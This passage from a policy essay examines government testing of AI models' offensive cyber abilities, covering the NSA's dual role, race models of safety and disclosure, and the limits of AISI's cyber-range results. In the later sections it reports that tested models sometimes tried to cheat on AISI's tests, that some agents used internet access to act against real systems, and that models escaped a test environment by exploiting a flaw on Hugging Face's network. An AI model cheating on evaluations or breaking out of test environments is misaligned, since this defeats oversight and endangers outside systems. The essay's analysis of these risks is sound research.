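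This know-how can stay useful longer than the flaws it helps to find. A flaw loses most of its value once users install the patch, whereas a good harness may need only small changes to work with the next model. The executive order makes the government's early access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use and confidentiality, but it does not rule out offensive use or require officials to discard what they built during the review. The unpublished framework may include both restrictions.

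However, private companies also have this know-how. Developers build harnesses for their own tests, and Booz Allen ran its tests as a private contractor. A harness tuned for a simulated network may also work less well against a real one that people are monitoring. Defenders need the same tools to search their own systems, so a ban on building them would hurt defence too.

A better answer is to control who can copy the evaluators' work. A testing body could keep its test harnesses and transcripts under rules like those for dangerous pathogens, and give other agencies only the results. Whether such rules would hold depends heavily on who employs the evaluators.

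### The NSA as judge and user

Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls this a significant choice because the decision could have gone to a civilian body such as NIST, and adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, the current director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads Cyber Command, which conducts the American military's operations in computer networks. He therefore judges how dangerous a model is while also commanding people who could use it in an attack.

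This matters most when a review finds a flaw in widely used software, because the agency can either help get it patched or keep it for its own break-ins. The director may also have reason to set a low threshold, because that would bring the agency more models early. Hickok points out that the order lets an intelligence agency help decide which outside organisations get early access, and those organisations may be the first to find and report the flaws. Officials acting in good faith can still get these decisions wrong by giving most weight to the mission they know best.

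The NSA was already an Anthropic customer. In June, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5, a later model, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

Many in Washington see nothing wrong with the NSA's double role. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One. The NSA also knows better than most civilian offices what a real attack requires, so a tester without its help might set the threshold too high or too low.

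The NSA has claimed that it can keep the two kinds of work apart. An official at its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center told The Washington Times (2024) that the centre's work with private companies had no role in offensive operations. Outsiders could not check this, and the arrangements have since changed. According to The Decoder, a new task force spanning the NSA and Cyber Command is working out how to run commercial models safely on top-secret networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and most of its technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center, which the agency set up in 2023 as part of the Collaboration Center. The 2024 assurance may still be true, since running a model safely on a secret network is not an attack. But people whose unit was set up to work with companies are now helping a military command put models into service.

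A civilian tester could avoid much of this. Before the order, intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order gave the decisive judgment to the NSA, whereas Britain placed AISI in its science department. But a civilian body protects against the double role only if it keeps the transcripts, harnesses and unpatched flaws away from military operators. CAISI doesn't clearly do so, because evaluators from other agencies may take part in its tests. Strict separation would also withhold some details that military defenders need. Even so, the double role would be easier to change than anything else described in this section, because it results from a recent choice about which agency should decide.

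### Scores and the language of a race

Some evaluations rank countries as well as models. Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index scores American and Chinese models on how well they carry out an attack, and the company concludes that the United States must "create and sustain cyber overmatch". Booz Allen sells cyber services to the government, so it stands to gain if officials agree. The company has already added newer models in an addendum that supersedes some of the original rankings. Developers release models so often that updates to a ranking like this can cause fresh alarm several times a year.

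The United States can use rankings to justify more spending whether they show that Chinese models are close to its own, which is a reason to hurry, or far behind, which is a reason to protect its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and frequently wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is stronger, and might even go to war with each expecting to win. The paper also argues that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that American policy should avoid provoking such a race. The paper is about much more powerful systems than those in today's cyber tests, but imprecise measurement is a problem for both.

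Talk of a race is older than these rankings, though. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission that called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI in 2024, almost a year before CAISI published its comparison of DeepSeek with American models. Official rankings may also displace worse ones, and now that CAISI publishes little, a contractor's index is likely to get more attention. The argument about rankings is probably the weakest part of the case, because politicians who want a race can use rankings from outside the government.

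### Capability scores in place of safety standards

Testing may also affect how safe a military system has to be before anyone uses it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (AI Now Institute, 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race is weakening the standards that normally apply to safety-critical systems, those whose failure can kill people. They blame AI companies and AI safety organisations for much of this, and also criticise government testers.

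The argument starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr distinguished between the size of a risk, which engineers can estimate, and how much risk people will accept, which in a democracy is for the public and its representatives to decide. The amount people will accept sets a risk threshold, above which someone has to act. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in ordinary life. He proposed a design target ten thousand times lower, at one death a year per 100 million people.

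Engineers can turn such thresholds into failure rates for particular equipment. On one common scale, a protective system at the lowest level may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%. A model that broke into a network in nine attempts out of ten would frighten most evaluators, but the same success rate would only just qualify an emergency shutdown system for the lowest level.

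Khlaaf and Myers West object that a capability test measures what a model can do on general tasks, while a safety assessment has to show how a particular system might fail in a particular setting. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a specific aircraft design against set requirements rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West say the Pentagon confused the two in Task Force Lima, set up to design a way of evaluating large AI models for defence. The task force relied on capability evaluations and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation.

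Khlaaf and Myers West use the Cold War to show that an arms race doesn't have to lower standards. Starr helped develop the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima and thought President Truman was right to use it. He nevertheless worked out strict limits for nuclear risk while the United States was competing with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that abandoning such limits for AI could leave the United States weaker, because rivals would exploit its unreliable systems.

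The comparison makes the Cold War look safer than it was, because Starr's figures were for civilian power stations and the nuclear forces were sometimes much less careful. Kempkey and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan on a rushed alert of nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base, during which a single crew could physically have launched them without authority. Haste weakened a safeguard in this case, which is evidence against the claim that competition left safety standards intact and supports the fear behind the paper.

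Part of the paper is also out of date. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West could describe AI as a support tool with unproven military value, but models have since carried out intrusions on their own. Their point about thresholds still holds, and it matters more for a powerful system that fails unpredictably than for a weak one.

Defenders of testing can answer that testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't certify it as safe. The NSA's benchmark, for example, measures hacking ability, and a high score on it doesn't approve a model for choosing targets. They can also cite Cyber Command's first AI officer, Novotny, who said that existing military rules already cover the danger of hitting hospitals and schools, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). But in the same discussion he described the military's purpose, at some scale, as being "less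 secure and a little bit more dangerous". Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be useful when evaluators combine them with systematic safety methods. Testing lowers safety only if officials treat a capability score as a reason to skip the slower work of measuring failures, and there is little public evidence on how often they do.

### What should happen if this view is right

If testing speeds up arming, militaries should request money for an offensive capability soon after evaluators measure it, and hacking units should receive money and models before the owners of vulnerable networks receive patches. A general rise in military AI spending would be weaker evidence, because militaries were buying AI before these tests began. The evidence would be stronger if militaries were faster to adopt capabilities that governments had tested than capabilities that only companies had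 tested.

If this case is right, staff and harnesses should also move from testing offices to military units, and software makers should hear about some flaws found in reviews late or never. Both should happen more in the United States, where the NSA sets the threshold, than in Britain, where a science department runs the tests. Much of this would be secret, so the evidence may come only from audits and leaks.

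If government testing raises the risk of an arms race, we would expect officials to ask for more offensive spending whether a new ranking shows China close behind or far behind. The argument about rankings would be wrong if a wide American lead made Washington relax. We would also expect armed forces to start using models that have high capability scores but no measured failure rate for the job.

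The hardest test for this view comes when a company announces a dangerous capability that no government has examined. If the military rushes to acquire that model as quickly as it would one the government had tested, testing is probably not what drives the build-up.

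## The view that the effect depends on how close the rivals are

Defenders of government testing expect a better-informed state to behave more calmly, while critics expect it to treat any result as a reason to build. A third view is that the effect depends on the results. A state that learns its rival is far behind or far ahead gains little by taking risks, but one that learns its rival is close may take very large risks to get in front.

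*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2023), a peer-reviewed paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, develops this idea mathematically. It analyses two states racing for a powerful military technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon, that could cause a disaster for both. The paper doesn't discuss government evaluation, but it examines how safety changes when rivals learn each other's strength, and a published test result is one way they can learn it. From here on, "race model" means a mathematical model of such a contest, not an AI model.

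### How the race model works

Each state begins with a research capability, x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and an upper limit, µ. The state then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. A state with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.7 performs at 0.5, and could reach 1.2 by dropping safety.

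Only the winner uses the technology. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the technology has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. In the basic version, the loser's safety makes no difference.

Better performance improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a logistic formula:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

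Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its lead. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leading state's chance approaches 100%. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where luck matters because nobody knows which ideas will work. They expect it to be high when a new technology is a new version of an existing one.

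A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state loses when its rival wins safely. At η = 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1, which is hardly better than a disaster. State 1 therefore chooses its safety level to maximise:

s₁ × (chance that state 1 wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × (chance that state 2 wins)

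Cutting safety makes a win more likely but less valuable, because the win may end in disaster. Greater enmity makes states cut safety more, and greater decisiveness usually does too.

### What the states know

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions. When capabilities are unknown, neither state knows its own or its rival's. When they are private, each state knows only its own. When they are public, each state knows both.

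In the model, the risk is provably never higher when states don't know their own strength than when each knows only its own. A state that doesn't know its strength has an even chance of being the weaker side and can't tell whether cutting safety would help it. Once states know their own strength, strong ones can be careful because they expect to win, while weak ones cut safety because they expect to lose. The danger is greatest when both are weak, because the winner will then have cut safety.

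When capabilities are public, the gap between the two states matters most. A leader that is far ahead can take every safety precaution and still win. If the rival is close, the leader has to cut precautions to stay ahead, the rival does the same in response, and both can end up with almost none.

### A worked example

The calculation is simplest when m is so high that the better performer always wins. Suppose both capabilities are public, x for the leader and y for the laggard, and the leader chooses safety s. The laggard gets (1 − η)s if the leader wins, so it prefers to win if it can do so with its own safety above that level. The leader must therefore keep s low enough that the laggard can't overtake it even by cutting its own safety to (1 − η)s. The limit is where x − s = y − (1 − η)s, which gives s = (x − y)/η. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety is min(1, (x − y)/η).

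With η = 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. A gap of 0.45 gives a 50% chance, and a gap of 0.9 or more gives no chance of disaster.

When capabilities are private, the formula in the same limit is min(1, x/(1 + η)), so a state's safety depends only on its own strength. The table applies both formulas to four pairs of states, again with η = 0.9.

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Gap | Chance of disaster, private | Chance of disaster, public |
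|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 1.24 | 0.09 | 30% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 90% | 90% |

Publicity does the most harm in the first row, where each state is strong and would have been fairly careful if it had known only its own strength. In the third row, publicity removes the danger because the leader learns it has nothing to fear. The two weak states in the last row are dangerous with or without publicity.

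Capability and safety are in the same units, so a gap of 1 equals the whole advantage that a state would gain by abandoning safety. Suppose, for illustration, that China is seven months behind, roughly the figure Rosen and Covino gave. If dropping all safety work would save a developer three months, the rivals are far apart and the formula gives a zero chance of disaster. If it would save two years, the gap is only 0.29 and the chance of disaster is 68%. So the number of months between two countries isn't enough to show whether they are dangerously close. That also requires an estimate of how much time a developer could gain by neglecting safety, and tests of hacking ability don't measure this.

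### When public knowledge is the greater danger

Judging a policy of publishing results requires the average risk over all possible pairs of rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot this for µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6. As m falls, a slight edge no longer settles the race, so close rivals who know each other's strength soon stop cutting safety. States that know only their own strength respond more slowly, because the expected gap between them is larger and a small fall in m barely changes who wins. When m is close to 0, all states choose complete safety.

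The switch at 6 depends on those settings. At the same µ and η, the formulas for the limit of very high m give a chance of disaster of about 49% with either public or private knowledge, and 20% when capabilities are unknown. With a wider range of possible capabilities (µ = 3), the chance is 27% with public knowledge and 13% with private knowledge. With a narrower range (µ = 1), public knowledge is slightly safer, at 63% against 65%. A wider range makes it less likely that two states are close, but it reduces the chance that both are weak by even more. High decisiveness therefore makes publicity the greater danger only if the range of possible capabilities is wide enough.

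In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first AI, assuming that the team with the best performance always wins. They were surprised to find that information increases the risk. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this finding holds when enmity is high, and the 2013 model is the special case of their own in which m, the decisiveness of the race, has no limit. The two papers agree about close rivals in a highly decisive race, and the later one adds that publicity usually lowers the risk in less decisive races.

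Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify. Offensive cyber work looks less decisive than a race to superintelligence would be. A state that finds software flaws a few months before its rival gains an advantage, but patches and newer models soon erode it. If the first state to build a much more capable system could use it to stay ahead permanently, decisiveness would be very high. Publishing cyber test results could be safe if the advantage is temporary but dangerous if it is permanent. A government that believed the advantage was permanent might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

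In another race model, closing the gap between rivals can lower the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close, the laggard cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, as in the pattern above. But the shared risk falls if the laggard then catches up. In the worked example, by contrast, risk is highest when the rivals are exactly level. In both models, a laggard just behind the leader is dangerous, but the results differ at parity, so neither model is a sound basis for deliberately keeping a rival behind.

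### Why states may not reveal their strength

Emery-Xu and colleagues model states that are given their information at the start, whereas real governments choose what to disclose. Citing Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), they say that states prefer to keep their capabilities private because secrecy helps them bargain, even when it raises the risk of war. They also cite Kydd's finding that states perceived as weak tend to arm in private for the same reason. So a state may keep its test results secret even if publishing them would make everyone safer.

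Governments also have a reason to publish comparisons that show a large lead, since a discouraged rival may compete less, and to withhold those that show a small one. If they published selectively, a rival could treat their silence as evidence that the gap had narrowed. CAISI published its finding that DeepSeek lagged behind American models and has since largely stopped publishing. The reported reasons for the pause are unrelated to a narrowing gap, but an analyst in Beijing might still suspect one.

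### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model, each state chooses its level of safety once and can't react to the other's choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep improving a technology over time. As long as either firm continues, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm that stops can't restart. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but suggest that their analysis may also apply to the United States and China.

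Past a certain point, a firm would rather stop, even if its rival's technology stood still. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If detection is slow enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In the numerical example, constant racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, and this equilibrium exists only if the average detection delay is longer than 15 units. Even fairly poor monitoring therefore rules out this equilibrium in the example, as long as each firm is sure that the other is rational.

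But if each firm doubts that its rival is rational, better monitoring can make cooperation harder before it makes it easier. Suppose each firm gives the other only about an 8% chance of being rational and otherwise expects it never to stop. With slow monitoring, two rational firms can still stop at the same time. Once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, this is no longer possible, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units. In the example, this pattern appears only if each firm gives the other roughly a 7% to 12% chance of being rational, which is very low even for bitter rivals.

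The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* learn whether a rival has stopped, while the states in the earlier race model learn how strong a rival is. A single test result reveals at most a rival's strength. A series of tests could show whether a rival's models were still improving, which is closer to what a state would need to know before slowing down.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, lets firms choose their speed and resume after a pause. Safety research advances steadily, and firms face a risk of disaster when the leading technology gets ahead of it. Each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a new system. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. If the risk of disaster is high enough, the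 firms can keep to a safe pace however long it takes to notice a rival racing. At moderate levels of risk, they can do so only if that delay is short enough, and if the risk is low, they can't even with a short delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the delay by tracking progress on unreleased systems. This supports testing models before release, but only if the rival learns the results. The June order gives American officials, but not Beijing, an early view of American models. Such an arrangement could help two American companies trust each other without affecting relations between the United States and China.

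### How people behaved in an experimental race

All these race models assume that the competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put real people in a simple race. Participants played in pairs, and each chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each additional round had a 20% chance of ending it.

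Choosing Unsafe more often also raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither. Players facing a maximum of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%.

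Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest other pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players whose first choice was Unsafe were also more likely to choose Unsafe later, though this was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

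The evidence that falling behind causes unsafe behaviour is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again. These analyses were exploratory, so another experiment would have to confirm the results before anyone relied on them.

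To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of simple strategies in which the more successful ones spread. With strong selection, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 10% was always to choose Unsafe. At 60%, it was to start with Unsafe and then respond to the opponent's last move, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then respond. The settings that best fitted the human data had much weaker selection and more random behaviour. The simulation shows how a cycle of imitation could survive, though the participants may not have reasoned this way.

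The experiment can't settle whether public knowledge makes a race safer, because Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary what players knew. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disaster in the race models affects everyone. But if states resemble these players, news that a rival is cutting corners may provoke more imitation than news that it is strong. A government report that exposed weak safeguards in a rival's models could then have a worse effect than one that only measured their hacking ability.

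### Fixed strength, one winner and no war

Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's capability before the race starts because they think technology races are usually too short for a state to raise its military budget much. A laggard in their model can therefore respond to bad news only by changing its level of safety. A real laggard can also spend more, steal the leader's work or build on openly released models. A large gap that discourages it from cutting safety might also lead it to start a crash programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues list fixed budgets as a limitation and suggest letting states choose how much to spend. Until someone does so, the model can't show whether testing makes rivals build up faster.

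Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can't show whether testing makes war more likely, because the disasters in it come from the technology itself. They deliberately leave out the possibility that a state attacks to stop its rival from gaining the lead. Including it could reverse the model's reassuring result for distant rivals, because the weaker side might turn to sabotage and the stronger side might attack. They cite Bas and Coe (2016), who found that a strong state's estimate of when its rival will finish arming predicts preventive war better than the fact that the rival is arming. A test showing that the weaker state had almost caught up could provide such an estimate.

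The assumption of a single winner suits a race to superintelligence better than one for hacking tools, which several states can use at once. In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety also affect the chance of disaster. Each state then bears the full burden of its own safety work but gets only part of the benefit, so it does less. When both states' safety counts equally, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 56%, given unknown capabilities, very high decisiveness and the earlier settings of µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. But a state that loses one round of a contest over hacking tools can compete in the next, so losing does it less harm. This amounts to lower enmity and gives both sides more reason to be careful.

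### What a government test changes in these models

When a government tests its own country's models, it moves from the unknown condition towards the private one. Emery-Xu and colleagues' proof implies that this can only raise the risk or leave it unchanged. But the proof assumes that states already know how dangerous the technology is and exactly how much safety they gain from each sacrifice of performance. Real governments test partly to find these things out, and the proof leaves out the chance that a state becomes more careful after discovering an unexpected danger. Developers would also know a good deal about their models without a government test.

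Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions, and in each one both sides have the same kind of information. Government testing of a rival's models creates a different situation. American and Chinese officials can both download and measure an open-weight Chinese model, so both sides know something about China's strength, but only the United States has access to unreleased American models. A classified American test is therefore not a case of public knowledge, and its effect does not necessarily lie between those of private and public knowledge.

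A test can also change how much a government believes is at stake. Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity can be high either because the states are already rivals or because losing would badly damage a state's security. An alarming result could persuade a government that losing would be twice as damaging as it had thought. In the worked example, if the gap is 0.45 and η rises from 0.45 to 0.9, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%, although neither side has become more capable. If the same result convinced both governments that more computing power would reliably produce better hacking models, they would also see the race as more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can increase risk unnecessarily. Officials could therefore increase the risk by exaggerating a test result, even if they reported the gap correctly.

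Finally, a test may not measure the kind of strength that matters in the race model. Evaluators measure a finished AI model's performance, which a developer can raise either by being more capable or by neglecting safety. In all four pairs in the table, once capabilities are public, the leader and the laggard perform equally well, because the leader uses its advantage to be safer while the laggard gives up safety to keep pace. An evaluator who compared only performance would report a tie every time, even for the pair with a gap of 0.9. Testing with safeguards off partly corrects for this, but the score still reflects any time the developer saved by skipping safety work.

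## How accurately tests show a model's offensive strength

A cyber test shows only whether one version of a model, with one set of tools, reached a goal in a network that the evaluators built. Both sides of the dispute assume that a test can show how strong a state is. But to judge a country's offensive strength from a cyber test, an official has to assume that the model would also succeed where people are defending the network, that the tested set-up resembles what an attacker would use, and that the intrusion would lead to something of military value.

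### AISI's hardest range

The strongest public result so far came from Britain on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The range has stronger security controls than its predecessors and no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies partly on another outlet, says the reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

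The models started without login credentials on a machine connected to the network. AISI told them to obtain an administrator's credential for the research systems and gave them no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed in every attempt.

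The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Both models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. These prices cover only the use of the model, not the people who would choose a target and prepare an operation.

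The result fits OpenAI's own assessment, which rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists two ways a model can reach that level, and one is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tests something close to this in simulation.

### From a simulated network to a defended one

The table lists the many caveats AISI published, with the error each would probably cause if an official read the result as a forecast of a real attack. Some would lead the official to overestimate the model's offensive strength, and others to underestimate it.

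| Condition of the test | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Inflates the threat from ordinary users, but not from a state that holds the unrestricted model |
| Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team or AI system responded to incidents | Inflates |
| A set of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, was off because it worked badly in the simulation | Inflates |
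| The software patches dated from before September 2026 | Inflates for well-kept networks, but many real ones are further behind |
| A set-up error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside | Inflates |
| The goal was narrow: one administrator's credential | Inflates, if the official has sabotage or lasting access in mind |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old leftover systems | Unclear, since real networks are more complex but also contain more weak points |
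| The models had no internet access | Hides |
| AISI did not try better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide | Hides |

The missing security team is probably the most important of these. A 15-hour run gives alert staff plenty of time to notice the attack and cut the connection. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

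How much the missing defenders matter depends on the attacker's target. A state looking for any vulnerable supplier can try hundreds until it finds one that nobody is monitoring, but getting into a particular military command network requires beating the people who guard it, and Zero Energy provides almost no evidence about whether a model can do that.

Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments, tests models on real software and hardware rather than simulated networks. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" class. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the easy, medium and hard tasks. The newer model is therefore two to four and a half times as successful on these tasks, whereas on Zero Energy one model always succeeds and the other always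 fails. If evaluators count only solved runs, a model that completes most of a run scores zero, like one that makes no progress, so results from a single range can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap.

The July escape from a test environment also provides evidence from a live network, that of the AI model host Hugging Face. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports, based on OpenAI's preliminary account, that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained higher privileges and moved across systems. So the skills carry over to at least one real network, but one known success doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has counted comparable attempts that failed.

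The lack of cloud services in Zero Energy may matter less than it seems. In a separate project, AISI used frontier models to look for weaknesses in a cloud system. For under £150, one model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data.

### How much ten runs can show

Evaluators usually run a model on a range about ten times, so chance can affect the results a lot. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an example from The Last Ones, an earlier range that consists of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

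Mythos looks twice as good. A standard way to find the range of true success rates that fit such a result is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For a model that succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, the interval is 31% to 83%, and for one that succeeds in 3 of 10, it is 11% to 60%. These intervals overlap for about half their length. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Ten runs per model are therefore too few to rank the two firmly.

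Evaluators would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 60% and 30%. A run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with two earlier Anthropic models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so 84 runs for two models would cost roughly $7,000 at that price. That is a small sum for a government checking whether a rival has caught up, although the runs also take time and staff to supervise them.

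Twelve successes in 12 runs are much more informative, giving an interval of 76% to 100% for the success rate. But that interval accounts only for chance variation between runs on the same network. All 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra took place on one network with one set-up error, and another hundred runs there would reveal little about how the model would perform on a network built differently.

Scores can also be wrong in ways that more runs don't fix. Every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's cyber tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and cheating inflates a score if evaluators miss it.

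### From a model to a full system

An attacker uses a model with a harness, a budget and usually some skilled people. AISI keeps its standard set-up simple so that it can compare models over time. It allows each model only 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) in its short tasks, and says this understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million on its ranges, and expects performance to keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models.

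The rest of the system can add a lot to a model's performance. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said that extra training and human expertise helped its AI agents pass every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, he said that tests are still very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. His firm sells more realistic testing, so he has a reason to criticise existing tests, but AISI's own caveats support his view.

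AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, which is probably the main question for an armed force. When a model stalls halfway through a cyber range, evaluators often can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. Two models that stop at the same step could therefore differ greatly in their value to a military unit. An experienced operator could put a model that had lost track back on course in a few minutes, but a model without the skill would need an expert to do the hard part.

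Each result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. An early version of Mythos Preview did not solve Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, but a later version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. A foreign analyst who knew only the model's name and its first result would have underestimated the later version.

Making tests safer may make them less realistic. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests, because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that in a small number of runs the agents used that access to act against real systems, and that AISI has since tightened its controls. Tightening them was right, but a model that can't look anything up or download a tool may do worse in a test than it would for an attacker who gave it internet access.

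### From an intrusion to a military effect

An administrator's credential alone is of little use to an army. An attacker also has to choose a system that matters in a war, get into it from outside, stay hidden until the right moment, and cause damage that the enemy can't repair within the hour. Public tests cover very little of this. The closest is Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a power station. Mythos attempted it only ten times, so its success rate is very uncertain, and the models began with access to an undefended network. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), British officials expect AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, but the published tests neither confirm nor contradict that forecast.

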